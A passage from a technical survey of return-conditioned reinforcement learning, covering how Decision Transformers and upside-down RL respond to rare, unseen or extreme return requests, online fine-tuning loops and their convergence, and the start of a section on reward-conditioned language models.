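$$\sqrt{(c - 50)^2 + \tfrac{100^2}{12}}$$

If it follows every request up to c perfectly and scores c for anything higher, the error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{(100 - c)^3}{300}}$$

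The table compares these values with the measured errors on HalfCheetah, using the top scores that Yang and Zhang list for each method.

| Method and log | Top score | Error if it ignores requests | Error if it follows up to its top score | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, medium-replay | 36.6 | 31.8 | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| Decision Transformer, medium | 42.6 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
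| Decision Transformer, medium-expert | 86.8 | 46.8 | 2.8 | 19.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, medium-replay | 57.1 | 29.7 | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, medium | 65.3 | 32.7 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, medium-expert | 98.8 | 56.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

On the medium-replay log, the plain Decision Transformer would have an error of about 30 whether it followed every achievable request or none. Its measured error of 30.9 is therefore compatible with the close match reported in 2021 and with the small error that Tanaka and colleagues found within that log's range. Q-ALIGN DT follows requests almost perfectly up to its top score on all three logs. Part of its lower error comes from its ability to reach higher scores.

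Tanaka and colleagues requested only returns within the log's range, but the returns obtained in HalfCheetah still did not follow the requests when the log came from a single policy. The range of requests therefore does not fully explain the results. The 2021 result seems to hold for HalfCheetah when the log is varied and the request falls within the log's range of returns.

### How the return input works inside a policy

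Another way to check whether a policy uses its request is to measure how much each input affects its choice of action. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*, Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024) replaced the neural network with simpler models, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In a forest, each input's importance score reflects how well splitting the data on that input separates the actions. In principle, these scores show how much the agent relies on the requested return. In a shorter version of the paper, they chart scores for the state, return and horizon in CartPole, but discuss only the pole's angle, which ranks highest.

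A high importance score also would not show that an agent obtains the return it was asked for. Each agent in the longer paper received one request per task. The forest averaged 188 on CartPole when asked for 200. On the lunar-landing task, it averaged −55 when asked for 57, and a neural network averaged −157 when asked for 49. These agents had only 500 training episodes.

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Joseph Bloom, 2023) traces the effect of the requested return through a very small Decision Transformer. The model has one layer with two attention heads, and its only inputs are the current state and return. It has to cross a grid while obstacles move at random. It receives −1 for hitting an obstacle or a wall, up to 1 for reaching the goal, with less for slower runs, and 0 for doing neither.

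The curve of obtained against requested returns was S-shaped. The obtained return was close to the requested one for requests of −1, 0 and about 0.9, but a request for 0.3 tended to produce a return nearer 0.8, which was much more common in the log. At 0.9, the agent avoided obstacles and went to the goal. At 0, it avoided both the obstacles and the goal. At −1, it still avoided the goal but no longer avoided obstacles. It avoided walls at every setting, although hitting one would also have given −1.

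Joseph Bloom then disabled two heads in the network by replacing their output with its average. Without the first, an agent asked for −1 entered the goal when approaching from above, and without the second, an agent asked for 0.9 walked into obstacles. At least in this model, the request therefore changed behaviour through identifiable parts of the network. Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and chose training settings that would make the model easier to interpret.

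The second head also complicates the attention argument of Tanaka and colleagues. A high return token pushes the agent to move forward. When an obstacle blocks the path, the head shifts its attention from the return token to the state, which removes that push and adds a signal against moving forward. The policy obtains a high return partly by attending less to the return token, so low attention alone does not show that the requested return has no influence.

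## Requests for rare or unseen returns

In a deterministic environment, and with unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy can obtain any return that the policy that generated its training data sometimes obtains. Real logs are finite, and the high returns users want are often rare or missing. Learning to obtain a rare return may take more data than anyone could collect. If a return is missing, the training data don't determine what the policy does when asked for it.

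### Rare returns

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how severe this problem can be, using a four-state example with no randomness in the environment. The agent starts in s₁, where action a₁ leads to s₂ and action a₂ leads to s₃. Each time it takes a₁, it earns 1 in s₂ and 0.5 in s₃. Taking a₂ in either state leads to s₄, where it earns nothing. The best plan is to go to s₂ and keep taking a₁.

The data policy takes a₁ only 10% of the time in s₂, but half of the time in s₃. To collect a return of k, it must take a₁ k times in a row in s₂, or 2k times in s₃. The probability of that return falls roughly as 0.1ᵏ after the better first action and as 0.25ᵏ after the worse one. At k = 5, the second probability is about 98 times the first, so a policy asked for a return of 5 strongly favours the worse action.

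Requesting a higher return strengthens this preference until the request exceeds what s₃ can provide. In 20-step episodes, this happens at a return of 10, which requires at least ten rare actions in a row in s₂. The data policy does this less than once in ten billion episodes. In general, a log needs about 10^(H/2) episodes of H steps before any useful request works. (A request for 0 does favour the better first action, but only because the data policy usually leaves s₂ at once and earns nothing.) A value-based method needs to see each action in each state, and a few hundred episodes would probably be enough for that.

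Rare returns are also hard for a network to learn accurately. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a second bound, on the average return lost because the network is imperfect:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le \frac{C}{\alpha} H^2 \sqrt{2L}$$

Here π_f follows the exact conditional probabilities and π̂_f is the trained network. L is the network's average prediction error over the whole log, and α is the lowest probability of the requested return in any state. C limits how much more often π_f visits a state than the data policy does. The bound divides by α because the network can be badly wrong about a return that makes up a thousandth of the log while L stays small. This loss can be large even without randomness, unlike the shortfall caused by luck. Under this guarantee, halving this part of the loss takes sixteen times as many episodes, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not know whether that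 rate is the best possible.

They tested the effect of rare returns with a point moving on a plane towards a goal region in the centre. The log held 100 episodes of 400 steps, all from a random walk that tended to drift to the top right. They labelled this log with three different reward functions:

- **Dense:** 1 inside the goal, falling gradually with distance outside it.
- **Sparse:** 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere.
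- **Ring of fire:** 1 inside the goal, −1 in a ring around it, and 0 elsewhere.

With the dense reward, the Decision Transformer and the small network of Emmons and colleagues both did well, though not as well as the value-based method IQL. The first two struggled with the sparse reward. With the ring of fire, neither learned to get a positive return. Few episodes, if any, had one, because a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the larger ring around it.

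All three cases used the same kind of recorded movements, so the difference came from the reward labels. Badly chosen requests probably don't explain it, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six requests for the Decision Transformer and three for the small network, and counted the best result. A designer could therefore help a return-conditioned policy by choosing a reward that gives partial credit, without collecting better data.

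### Unseen returns

If no training episode has the requested return, the formula for the behaviour function gives zero divided by zero, and the training loss has no term for that request. Two networks can therefore have the same loss but respond to the request differently.

Suppose that in a robot's log, the force on a joint rises steadily with the return, from 1 for a return of 10 to 2 for a return of 20. Given a request for a return of 40, one network might continue the trend and apply a force of 4, while another might stay at 2. Both networks fit the log perfectly. The larger force might make the robot run faster or fall over.

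Users often request more than the maximum possible return, while Chen and colleagues suggest requesting the maximum to get expert behaviour. Networks respond in four main ways: they outperform the data, level off near the best behaviour they have learned, collapse, or behave the same whatever return is requested.

Chen and colleagues found that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could request a higher return than any logged episode had earned, and concluded that the Decision Transformer can sometimes extrapolate. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) asked a modified version of the small network for five times the highest logged return on Qbert and Seaquest, and it earned much more than the best logged episode on both.

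The high request may not explain the modified network's scores, because behaviour cloning did about as well without any request. On the usual Atari scale, the network scored 19.1 on Qbert and 1.4 on Seaquest, and cloning scored 17.3 and 2.1. The Decision Transformer's 2.4 on Seaquest was also close to the score for cloning. The grid test by Yamagata and colleagues is a more convincing case, because the Decision Transformer's average there was well above the best return in its log.

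Nguyen and colleagues trained both designs on the standard walking logs and always requested the expert's return, which is 100 on the usual scale. The small network did badly when trained on some logs that contain no returns close to 100.

| Log | Small network | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 34.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 53.4 |
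| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 56.4 |
| Average of nine logs | 64.6 | 66.7 |

The small network did no better than random play on HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, although the log contains much better episodes. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the request on Walker's medium-replay log, the small network's return rose until the request was near the best return in the log, then dropped sharply, while the Decision Transformer's levelled off. The two models' averages are close because the small network did much better on Hopper's medium-replay log, so a request beyond the data does not always cause a collapse.

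Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer is more stable because its return and state are separate tokens, which lets the attention layers give little weight to an unfamiliar return. To test this, they joined the two into one token. The modified transformer responded strongly to the requested return, and its performance fell quickly when they requested returns higher than any in the log.

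The Decision Transformer's low attention to the return may make it worse at following ordinary requests, but it also seems to protect the policy from extreme ones. If so, networks that make the return hard to ignore should be more vulnerable to extreme requests. A bachelor's thesis, *Low-Latency Language-Action Foundation Models via Upside-Down RL*, provides weak evidence against that as a general rule. Sawala adds the command after the transformer and reports that this design follows even unfamiliar commands more closely than the Decision Transformer does.

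A policy that ignores the requested return gives a flat curve at high requests, just like one whose results have levelled off. Testing lower requests distinguishes the two. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulation of medical treatment, using a log from a policy that imitates cautious clinicians. The Decision Transformer's results were close to those of behaviour cloning whether the request was 40% or 80% of the highest return in the log. Both requests were within the log's range, so there is little reason to expect this policy to react to higher ones.

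### Requests that leave the data during an episode

A request can match the log at the start of an episode and stop matching it later. This happens when an agent wanders in the corridor. Srivastava and colleagues cap requests, but this is only a partial fix because the cap does not account for where the agent is. The last step to the large prize gives 19, so the cap has to allow a request for 19 even when the agent is back on square 1 and can get at most 16.

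If rewards are positive, a request that is too high can move further out of range even while the agent does reasonably well. The small network used by Emmons and colleagues receives the average reward still wanted per remaining step. Suppose a user asks for 10,000 in 1,000 steps, or 10 per step, but the policy can earn at most 5 per step. If it earns 5 per step for the first 500 steps, it still needs 7,500 in the last 500, so the request has risen to 15 per step.

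| Steps taken | Return still wanted | Steps left | Average wanted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 500 | 7,500 | 500 | 15 |
| 900 | 5,500 | 100 | 55 |
| 999 | 5,005 | 1 | 5,005 |

The first request is twice what the policy can deliver, and the last is about a thousand times as much. These excessive requests may contribute to the collapses that Nguyen and colleagues observed, but they cannot be the only cause, because the modified Decision Transformer also failed even though it was given only the return still to be obtained.

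### Requests below the data

Very low returns can also be missing from the training data. Srivastava and colleagues train only on the best episodes collected so far, and they warn that the finished agent may not reliably follow requests for low returns because it trained on such returns only early on.

A robot that earns more than requested can end up in the same position during an episode, as Tanaka and colleagues' simulated ant did. Pei and colleagues show a milder failure in a small maze, where each step earns more reward the closer the agent is to the goal. Requests for 10, 40 and 80 gave returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. The error was largest for the lowest request, though each result comes from a single episode.

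An agent that fails to follow a low request earns more than the user wanted. This is a problem if the user had a reason for asking for less, such as wanting a more cautious treatment. Most of the remedies below were developed for high requests.

### Training the response to extreme requests

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning, gives the network training examples for requests beyond the log. It has two parts.

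The first part shows the network good episodes more often. The program sorts episodes into 20 bins by return and draws from bin b with probability

$$P(b) \propto \frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda}\,\exp\left(-\frac{R_{\max} - \bar R_b}{\kappa}\right)$$

where f_b is the bin's share of all episodes, R̄_b is its average return and R_max is the highest return in the log. The exponential favours bins with high returns. The first factor gives more weight to bins with many episodes, but only up to a point. With λ at 0.01, as in the robot tests, a bin with 10% of the episodes gets ten times the weight of a bin with 0.1%. Rare good episodes therefore appear more often in training, while the poorer ones still contribute. Training on only the best tenth worked less well.

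The second part deals with unseen requests directly. For episodes in the top 5% by return, the program adds a random amount ε to the return labels and trains the network to take the same actions as before:

$$\text{extra loss} = \big(a_t - \pi(s_t, R_t + \varepsilon)\big)^2$$

The program adds ε to an episode's return, choosing ε so that the total is at least the highest return in the log. For example, if the best episode returned 5,000, the program might label an episode that returned 4,800 as 7,000. Although this label is false, training on it teaches the network to respond to an impossible request with the best behaviour in the log.

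With the expert's return as the request, the small network's average over the nine walking logs rose from 64.6 to 76.5, an 18% improvement. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, its score rose from −0.4 to 40.4. The Decision Transformer's average improved by only 8%, from 66.7 to 71.9, which makes sense if it was already partly protected.

Showing the network good episodes more often was not enough to prevent the collapse. In tests on Walker, the small network's return still fell quickly once the requested return exceeded the highest in the log. The false labels prevented this, but only when Nguyen and colleagues applied them to the best episodes alone. Applying them to all episodes or to the top half gave poor results on the medium-replay log, because the network then learned to respond to extreme requests with mediocre behaviour.

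The false labels made little difference in AntMaze, because returns are either 0 or 1 and users have no reason to request more than 1. Drawing good episodes more often helped, and with both parts in use, it raised the small network's average from about 18 to about 30.

### Choosing a better request

A simpler approach is to replace any request above the log's maximum with that maximum. Nguyen and colleagues tested several fixed rules for the unmodified small network on the three Walker logs. The best choice was 0.8 times the maximum for the medium log and exactly the maximum for the other two. A fixed limit also rules out useful extrapolation. With their training method, requesting the expert's return did at least as well as the best of these rules on all three logs.

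When Emmons and colleagues tuned the request for each task, the small network averaged about seven points higher on the nine walking logs than when Nguyen and colleagues always requested the expert's return. But tuning usually means trying the policy in the real environment, which offline reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) treats choosing the request as a separate problem for a policy that plays many games, because no single number suits them all.

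A network can also choose its own requests. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) trains one network on many games and has it predict the return as well as the action. At each step, the program samples a request from an adjusted version of the predicted distribution:

$$P(R_t) \propto P_{\text{network}}(R_t \mid \text{history})\,\exp\left(\kappa\,\frac{R_t - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

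R_low and R_high are the lower and upper limits of the return range, and κ controls how strongly the program favours high returns. Suppose the range is 0 to 100, κ is 5, and the network predicts a return of 10 with probability 0.70, 50 with probability 0.29 and 90 with probability 0.01. After the adjustment, the program requests 10, 50 and 90 with probabilities of about 0.21, 0.63 and 0.16. It never requests a return that the network gives zero probability.

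Chen and colleagues used a similar adjustment to find shortest paths. The program samples a new request at every step, so after a bad start it requests a lower return instead of an impossible one. The method needs no change to training, but it depends on the network's predictions. In the four-state example, the network would have almost no episodes from which to learn that a return above 10 is possible. In an environment with randomness, a plausible high return may also have come mostly from luck.

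### Checking actions against a value estimate

Doctor, a method by Pei and colleagues, has the policy propose several actions, each for a return close to the one the user requested. A second output of the same network estimates the return that would follow each action, and the program takes the action whose estimate is closest to the user's request.

For example, suppose the estimates for three proposed actions are 62, 71 and 78. If the user asks for 70, the program takes the second action. If the user asks for 100, it takes the third, because 78 is the closest estimate. An impossibly high request therefore selects the proposed action with the highest estimated value, much as an extreme request does in Q-ALIGN DT.

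The remaining error at each step has two sources:

$$|R - Q^*(a)| \le \rho + 2\epsilon$$

Q*(a) is the true value of the chosen action if the policy then continues as well as the data support. ρ is the distance between the request and the nearest true value among the proposed actions, and ε is the largest error in the estimates. If ρ is 3 and ε is at most 5, the chosen action's true value is within 13 of the request. Proposing more actions can reduce ρ but not ε. The bound covers one decision and does not account for how errors add up over an episode.

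Pei and colleagues tested Doctor with and without this check on three medium logs and measured the average gap between the requested and obtained returns.

| Robot | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Hopper | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Walker | 28.6 | 12.0 |

The improvement on Hopper is smaller than the spread between training runs. In another test, the best episodes were removed from two medium-replay logs, and the requested returns ranged up to and beyond the highest that remained. Doctor followed the requests more closely than the Decision Transformer, including for returns near the highest in the remaining data. Proposing more actions also helped, and the check added little to the running time.

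With very high requests, Doctor averaged 85.5 on the nine walking logs, compared with 75.2 for the Decision Transformer. On three ball mazes, which require stitching, Doctor averaged 93.0 and the Decision Transformer 26.0. As with other methods that add a value estimate, much of this gain probably comes from choosing high-value actions rather than from responding better to the requested number.

In the medical simulation, Doctor did respond to the request. The table shows its results relative to behaviour cloning.

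| Request, as a share of the highest logged return | Clinical return | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% higher | 52% lower |
| 80% | 65% higher | 40% lower |

Requesting the higher return brought more benefit and more adverse events than requesting the lower one. A clinician might want to choose between these outcomes, but the user sets only the return, and the rate of adverse events depends on how the reward function weighs them.

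### Strengthening a familiar condition

A user who wants better behaviour can also keep a request that the log supports and increase its influence. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) does this with guidance, a technique from diffusion models, which generate images or actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Like the method that strengthened the robots' "positive" label, it exaggerates the difference a condition makes to the model's output. For action probabilities, it amounts to

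$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, R)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\right)^w$$

Setting w to 0 gives behaviour cloning, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Values above 1 push the policy further toward the condition. In the earlier example with actions A and B, ordinary conditioning on a return of 10 raised the probability of the rare action B from 10% to 74%. Setting w to 2 raises it to about 99%, although the requested return is still one found in the log.

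The user can change the guidance weight w after training to control how far the policy departs from the data. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* shows that raising w can increase the expected return if the condition becomes more likely as an action's advantage rises. A high return that mostly reflects luck does not meet this requirement, and raising w when conditioning on such a return can make the policy choose riskier actions.

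If the probabilities are computed exactly, guidance never chooses an action that the data policy never takes. A real network only approximates them, so a large guidance weight w can still produce actions outside the data, as Amin and colleagues found with their robots.

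## Training on the policy's own results

A fixed log of episodes limits which returns a policy can learn to obtain, but a policy that can act in its environment can add to the log. The training program sets a target return slightly above what past episodes usually obtained, runs the policy, labels each new episode with the return it obtained, and trains the policy on the new episodes.

In the last section's example, the robot's joint force rises from 1 for a return of 10 to 2 for a return of 20. A request for 22 is just above the returns in the log, and a network that continues the trend applies a force of 2.2. If the robot earns 21, the log gains a correct example of how to earn 21, and the next request can go a little higher. If the robot falls over and earns 5, the log gains a correct example of how to earn 5, which doesn't show what would have earned 22.

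### The upside-down loop

Srivastava and colleagues trained their agents this way from the start. The program first stores a few episodes of random actions, then repeats four steps:

1. Train the network on the stored episodes. The store keeps only the Z best episodes so far, where Z is a fixed number.
2. Take a fixed number of the best stored episodes and compute the mean M and standard deviation S of their returns, along with their mean length.
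3. Draw requested returns at random between M and M + S, and use the mean length as the horizon.
4. Run a fixed number of new episodes with these requests and add them to the store.

If the best four episodes returned 100, 110, 130 and 140, then M is 120, S is about 16, and the requests fall between 120 and 136, all below the record of 140. Because the policy samples its actions, returns scatter around the request, and some may exceed 140. The store keeps those episodes and drops the worst ones, so the agent improves through selection as well as extrapolation. If the best returns become nearly equal, S shrinks towards zero and the requests barely exceed what the agent already obtains.

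Keeping only the best episodes can make the finished agent unreliable at following requests for low reward. Where luck affects the results, it also fills the store with episodes that scored well by chance.

The four test tasks had different thresholds for counting as solved. Srivastava and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times per task.

| Task | Training steps | Solved at | Result for upside-down reinforcement learning |
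|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar landing | 10 million | 200 | Solved; level with DQN, behind A2C |
| Doom game | 10 million | 750 | Well ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimming robot | 5 million | 360 | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| Double pendulum | 5 million | 9,100 | Most runs reached about 9,300, but slowly |

TRPO and PPO are policy-gradient methods, and DDPG adjusts a policy using value estimates. They typically solved the double pendulum task within a million steps, while some runs of upside-down reinforcement learning never solved it and one stalled at the start.

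When all reward was delayed to the last step, the only older method that still did well on lunar landing was a version of A2C that looked 20 steps ahead, and it did so only with very few hyperparameter settings. Versions that looked 50 or 100 steps ahead failed, as did DQN with a memory. On the double pendulum, upside-down reinforcement learning did better with delayed reward than with immediate reward, and came close to what PPO achieved with immediate reward.

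Srivastava and colleagues also point out a flaw in Kumar and colleagues' similar loop, which keeps the request fixed throughout an episode. If every step earns a reward of 1, states late in an episode appear in the training data only with low returns-to-go. At run time, the policy reaches those states with its original high request, a combination it never trained on.

### Fine-tuning a Decision Transformer

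The loop can also start from a policy already trained on a log. In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) first train a policy on the log, then fill a store with the log's best episodes. After each new episode, the program relabels it with the returns it achieved, puts it in the store in place of the oldest episode, and trains the policy again.

The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action for continuous controls, so it explores little. The online version outputs a distribution over actions, and training keeps the distribution's entropy, a measure of its randomness, above a floor β:

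$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, R)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi_\theta) \ge \beta$$

The first part of the training objective is ordinary imitation of the stored actions. The minimum level of randomness applies to the average over 20 consecutive steps, so the policy can act precisely at some steps and explore at others. A version without this randomness became unstable during fine-tuning on Hopper, and a version without relabelling soon stopped improving.

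Zheng and colleagues ask for twice the expert's return in every new episode, which worked better than requests that rose with the stored returns. Asking for exactly the expert's return did about as well, scoring 95.7 on Hopper's medium log compared with 97.5 for twice the return. This fits the earlier finding that the Decision Transformer's results tend to level off at extreme requests.

After 200,000 steps of practice, the transformers' average score over eight walking logs rose by 6.2 points, to 75.6. IQL, the value-based method, started higher but gained only 0.7 points, to 74.7. More than half of the transformers' total gain came from Hopper's medium log, where the score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. Practice made almost no difference on HalfCheetah's two logs. An ordinary reinforcement learning method trained from scratch scored 55.7 on HalfCheetah after the same number of steps, compared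 with 42.2 and 40.4 for the fine-tuned transformers.

Fine-tuning also weakened the effect of the request. Before fine-tuning, the return obtained on Hopper rose with the requested return until the request reached about 0.85 on the scale Zheng and colleagues use. After fine-tuning, it levelled off once the request reached about 0.1, so nearly any request produced the same high return.

Every new episode comes from the same request, so differences in return between these episodes mostly reflect chance in the sampled actions. The return label therefore gives little information about which policy was acting. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as training the policy for every achieved return to match the single policy that acts on the high request. The medium logs also come from one policy, so they cause the same problem even without a loop.

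### When the starting data are poor

The loop needs some episodes that do better than before, and a high request may not produce any if the log is bad. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, show this with a one-step task. The action a is a number from −1 to 1, and the return is

$$r(a) = \begin{cases} (a+1)^2 & \text{if } a \le 0 \\ 1 - 2a & \text{if } a > 0 \end{cases}$$

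The best action is 0, which returns 1. The log contains only actions near the two ends of the action range, with returns close to zero or negative. When asked for a return of 1, the Online Decision Transformer had no example to follow, and it did not find the best action through its own attempts.

A value-based method found the peak quickly. Near both −1 and 1, the return rises as the action moves towards the middle, and a network that estimates the return of each action can learn this from the log.

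Improving an action requires knowing how the return changes with the action, ∂R/∂a, but the transformer learns how the action changes with the return, ∂a/∂R. In general, one does not determine the other. In this task, the actions −0.5 and 0.375 both give a return of 0.25, so even knowing exactly which actions produce each return would not give a single direction in which to change the action.

Yan and colleagues also work out when a high request does favour better actions. Suppose that returns from a state, and returns after each action in it, follow Laplace distributions, whose probability falls off exponentially on both sides of the average. If all have the same spread σ and the request R is above the averages V and Q, the factor that reweights each action is

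$$\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)} = \frac{e^{-(R - Q(s,a))/\sigma}}{e^{-(R - V(s))/\sigma}} = e^{A(s,a)/\sigma}$$

A high request would then work like a value-based method that imitates actions more strongly the higher their advantage A, and the size of the request would not matter. Yan and colleagues call the assumption impractical, but it shows that the improvement depends on the ratio of two very small probabilities. If the log has no returns near R, it contains no data for estimating that ratio.

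The theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues gives an upper bound on the shortfall that contains 1/α, where α is the probability of the requested return. Yan and colleagues show that, for requests above the best logged return, 1/α probably grows at least as fast as the square of the request if the possible returns are discrete, or as the request raised to the power 1.5 if they are continuous and their distribution is smooth enough.

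The theorem's limit on the shortfall loosens as the requested return rises. This allows a larger shortfall but doesn't prove that one occurs, so they go too far in concluding that the obtained return must fall. In the theorem, the shortfall comes from randomness in the environment, and their one-step task has none. Poor extrapolation better explains the failure on that task.

To fix this, Yan and colleagues add a value term to the training loss, as Hu and colleagues did for fixed logs. The term has a weight of 0.1, and its estimates come from TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG. The table shows average scores after up to 500,000 steps of practice on the walking robots and a million on the other tasks. "Value term only" is the same transformer fine-tuned without imitation.

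| Starting logs | Online Decision Transformer | IQL | Value term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, random | 17.6 | 22.8 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| Walking robots, medium and medium-replay | 73.9 | 72.5 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Simulated hand | 38.7 | 61.1 | 31.9 | 87.8 |
| Ant in small and medium mazes | 4.0 | 80.3 | 29.1 | 93.2 |

On the walking robots, the gain over the Online Decision Transformer is largest for random logs, as expected from the one-step task. The value term accounts for nearly all of the performance there, and imitating relabelled episodes adds little. Imitation matters much more for the hand and the mazes. On the hand tasks, the value term alone often ruined an initially good policy. In the large mazes, combining the value term with imitation scored 0, while IQL averaged 61.0.

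The Online Decision Transformer's low maze score may not be typical. In the smallest maze, Zheng, Zhang and Grover reported a rise from 53.1 to 88.5, whereas Yan and colleagues, who subtracted 1 from every reward during training, saw a fall from 54.0 to 15.9. The subtraction changes the returns the transformer learns from. Yan and colleagues also tried raising the requested return slowly, as the upside-down loop does, but found that this did not solve the problem of poor data.

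*Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses value estimates at three points. In training, the loss gives more weight to imitating actions with a high advantage, and a second term favours actions with a high estimated value. At run time, the model starts from several requests and predicts the next five steps for each. The program then takes the first action of the prediction with the highest total value. The practice loop uses the same store of whole episodes and the same relabelling as the Online Decision Transformer.

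Over nine walking logs, practice raised the value-guided method's average from 84.1 to 94.2 and the Online Decision Transformer's from 61.1 to 77.9. The value-guided method gained less from practice but finished higher because it started higher. On the six logs also used in Yan and colleagues' walking tests, it averages 85.9 and their simpler method averages 88.9, although the amount of practice may differ.

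*Value-Guided Decision Transformer* reports maze results that warrant more caution. It lists a score of 110 in the smallest maze, where 100 already means reaching the goal every time, and gives two different starting scores, 30 and 20, for the same medium maze.

### Where repeated rounds lead

A loop that improves in tests might still settle on a poor policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, study this without the complications of networks and limited data. They assume a finite environment and exact probabilities, and each round trains only on episodes from the latest policy. Leaving the horizon aside, a round changes the policy to

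$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s, g) = \bar\pi_n(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_n(g \mid s, a)}{P_n(g \mid s)}$$

Here g is the requested result, which can be a final state or a return, and P_n is the probability of achieving it in round n. The equation is the earlier reweighting identity, with the previous round's policy as the data policy. The bar marks an average over all the requests given to that policy, because hindsight labelling discards each episode's original request.

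That average can make a good policy worse. In their example, an episode has one step and ends in state 0 or state 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to state 1, and the probabilities are swapped for action 1. Half of the requests are for state 0 and half are for state 1. The best policy takes the action more likely to reach the requested state and succeeds 60% of the time.

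Suppose the loop starts from this best policy and runs 1,000 episodes. The agent takes each action 500 times. Of the 500 episodes that end in state 0, 300 began with action 0 and 200 with action 1. After training, a policy asked for state 0 takes action 0 only 60% of the time, so its success rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

Further rounds leave it at 0.52. Starting from random actions gives the same result, so the loop "diverges" in the sense that it settles on a suboptimal policy.

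Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues prove that this happens more widely. The policies cannot converge to the best ones if, in some state with one step left, two requests share no best action and every action has some chance of achieving either request.

The mix of requests matters in this example. If every request is for state 1, the formula multiplies the odds of action 1 over action 0 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in each round, so the policy approaches the best behaviour for that request. But the odds of action 1 when state 0 is requested grow by the same factor, so the policy eventually takes action 1 whatever the request. The Online Decision Transformer, which also uses a single request during online training, became much less responsive to other requests in a similar way.

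Training on the results of one repeated request makes the policy better at obtaining exactly that return. Pursuing it can still be a bad gamble, as in the earlier choice between a certain 10 and a small chance of 100.

The loss from mixed requests shrinks to zero as the environment becomes deterministic. If each action leads to its usual state with probability p, the loop in the two-state example falls short of the best success rate by (2p − 1)(1 − p). The gap is 0.08 when p is 0.9, less than 0.01 when p is 0.99, and zero when p is 1.

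Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove related results for finite environments in general:

- **No randomness.** The loop converges to optimal policies.
- **A fixed number of rounds.** The success rate is continuous at every environment without randomness, so a small enough amount of chance changes it only slightly.
- **Unlimited rounds.** Similar continuity holds for the policies the loop keeps returning to, with explicit error limits, in two special cases. One puts a condition on where episodes start and which requests they receive. The other requires the environment without randomness to have only one optimal policy.
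- **A version with forced exploration.** If each round mixes some uniformly random action into the new policy, the results for unlimited rounds hold without those special conditions. This version closely resembles the Online Decision Transformer, which also keeps its policy random.

The general case remains open for the plain loop with unlimited rounds. Continuity can also fail at environments that already involve chance, where a tiny change in the odds can make the loop's success rate jump.

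"Optimal" in these results means most likely to fulfill whatever request the agent receives. An agent that reliably earns 2 when asked for 2 is optimal for that request, even if it could earn 16. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues leave out neural networks and limited data, so their theorems do not cover requests that a network must extrapolate to. The theorems also take the distribution of requests as given, but Srivastava and colleagues found that the choice of requests can determine whether learning progresses or stalls.

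## Language models conditioned on reward

When a language model writes a reply, it acts as a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the return is a score for the finished reply. To condition the model on reward, a developer puts the score, or a *control token* that stands for it, before the scored text.

The earlier problems of randomness and stitching episodes together mostly disappear when a language model writes a single reply. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the environment has no randomness. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so there are no shared states at which to stitch episodes together. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, therefore expected return conditioning to do about as well as value-based methods on text. Randomness returns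 when the score depends on what another person writes in answer.

### One scored text

A training document might read, "The train leaves at nine. Only an idiot would miss it." A classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is toxic, say 0.0003 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The program puts a "good" token before the first sentence and a "bad" token before the second. The model then trains on the marked document as usual, by predicting each token from the ones before it.

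To get polite text, the user puts the good token at the start of the prompt. By the reweighting identity, a model that had learned its data perfectly would then continue the text as the high-scoring training sentences do. Insults stay in the training data, so the model can still learn grammar and facts from them, but it learns to associate them with the bad token.

For a document with segments x₁ to xₙ and control tokens c₁ to cₙ, training maximises

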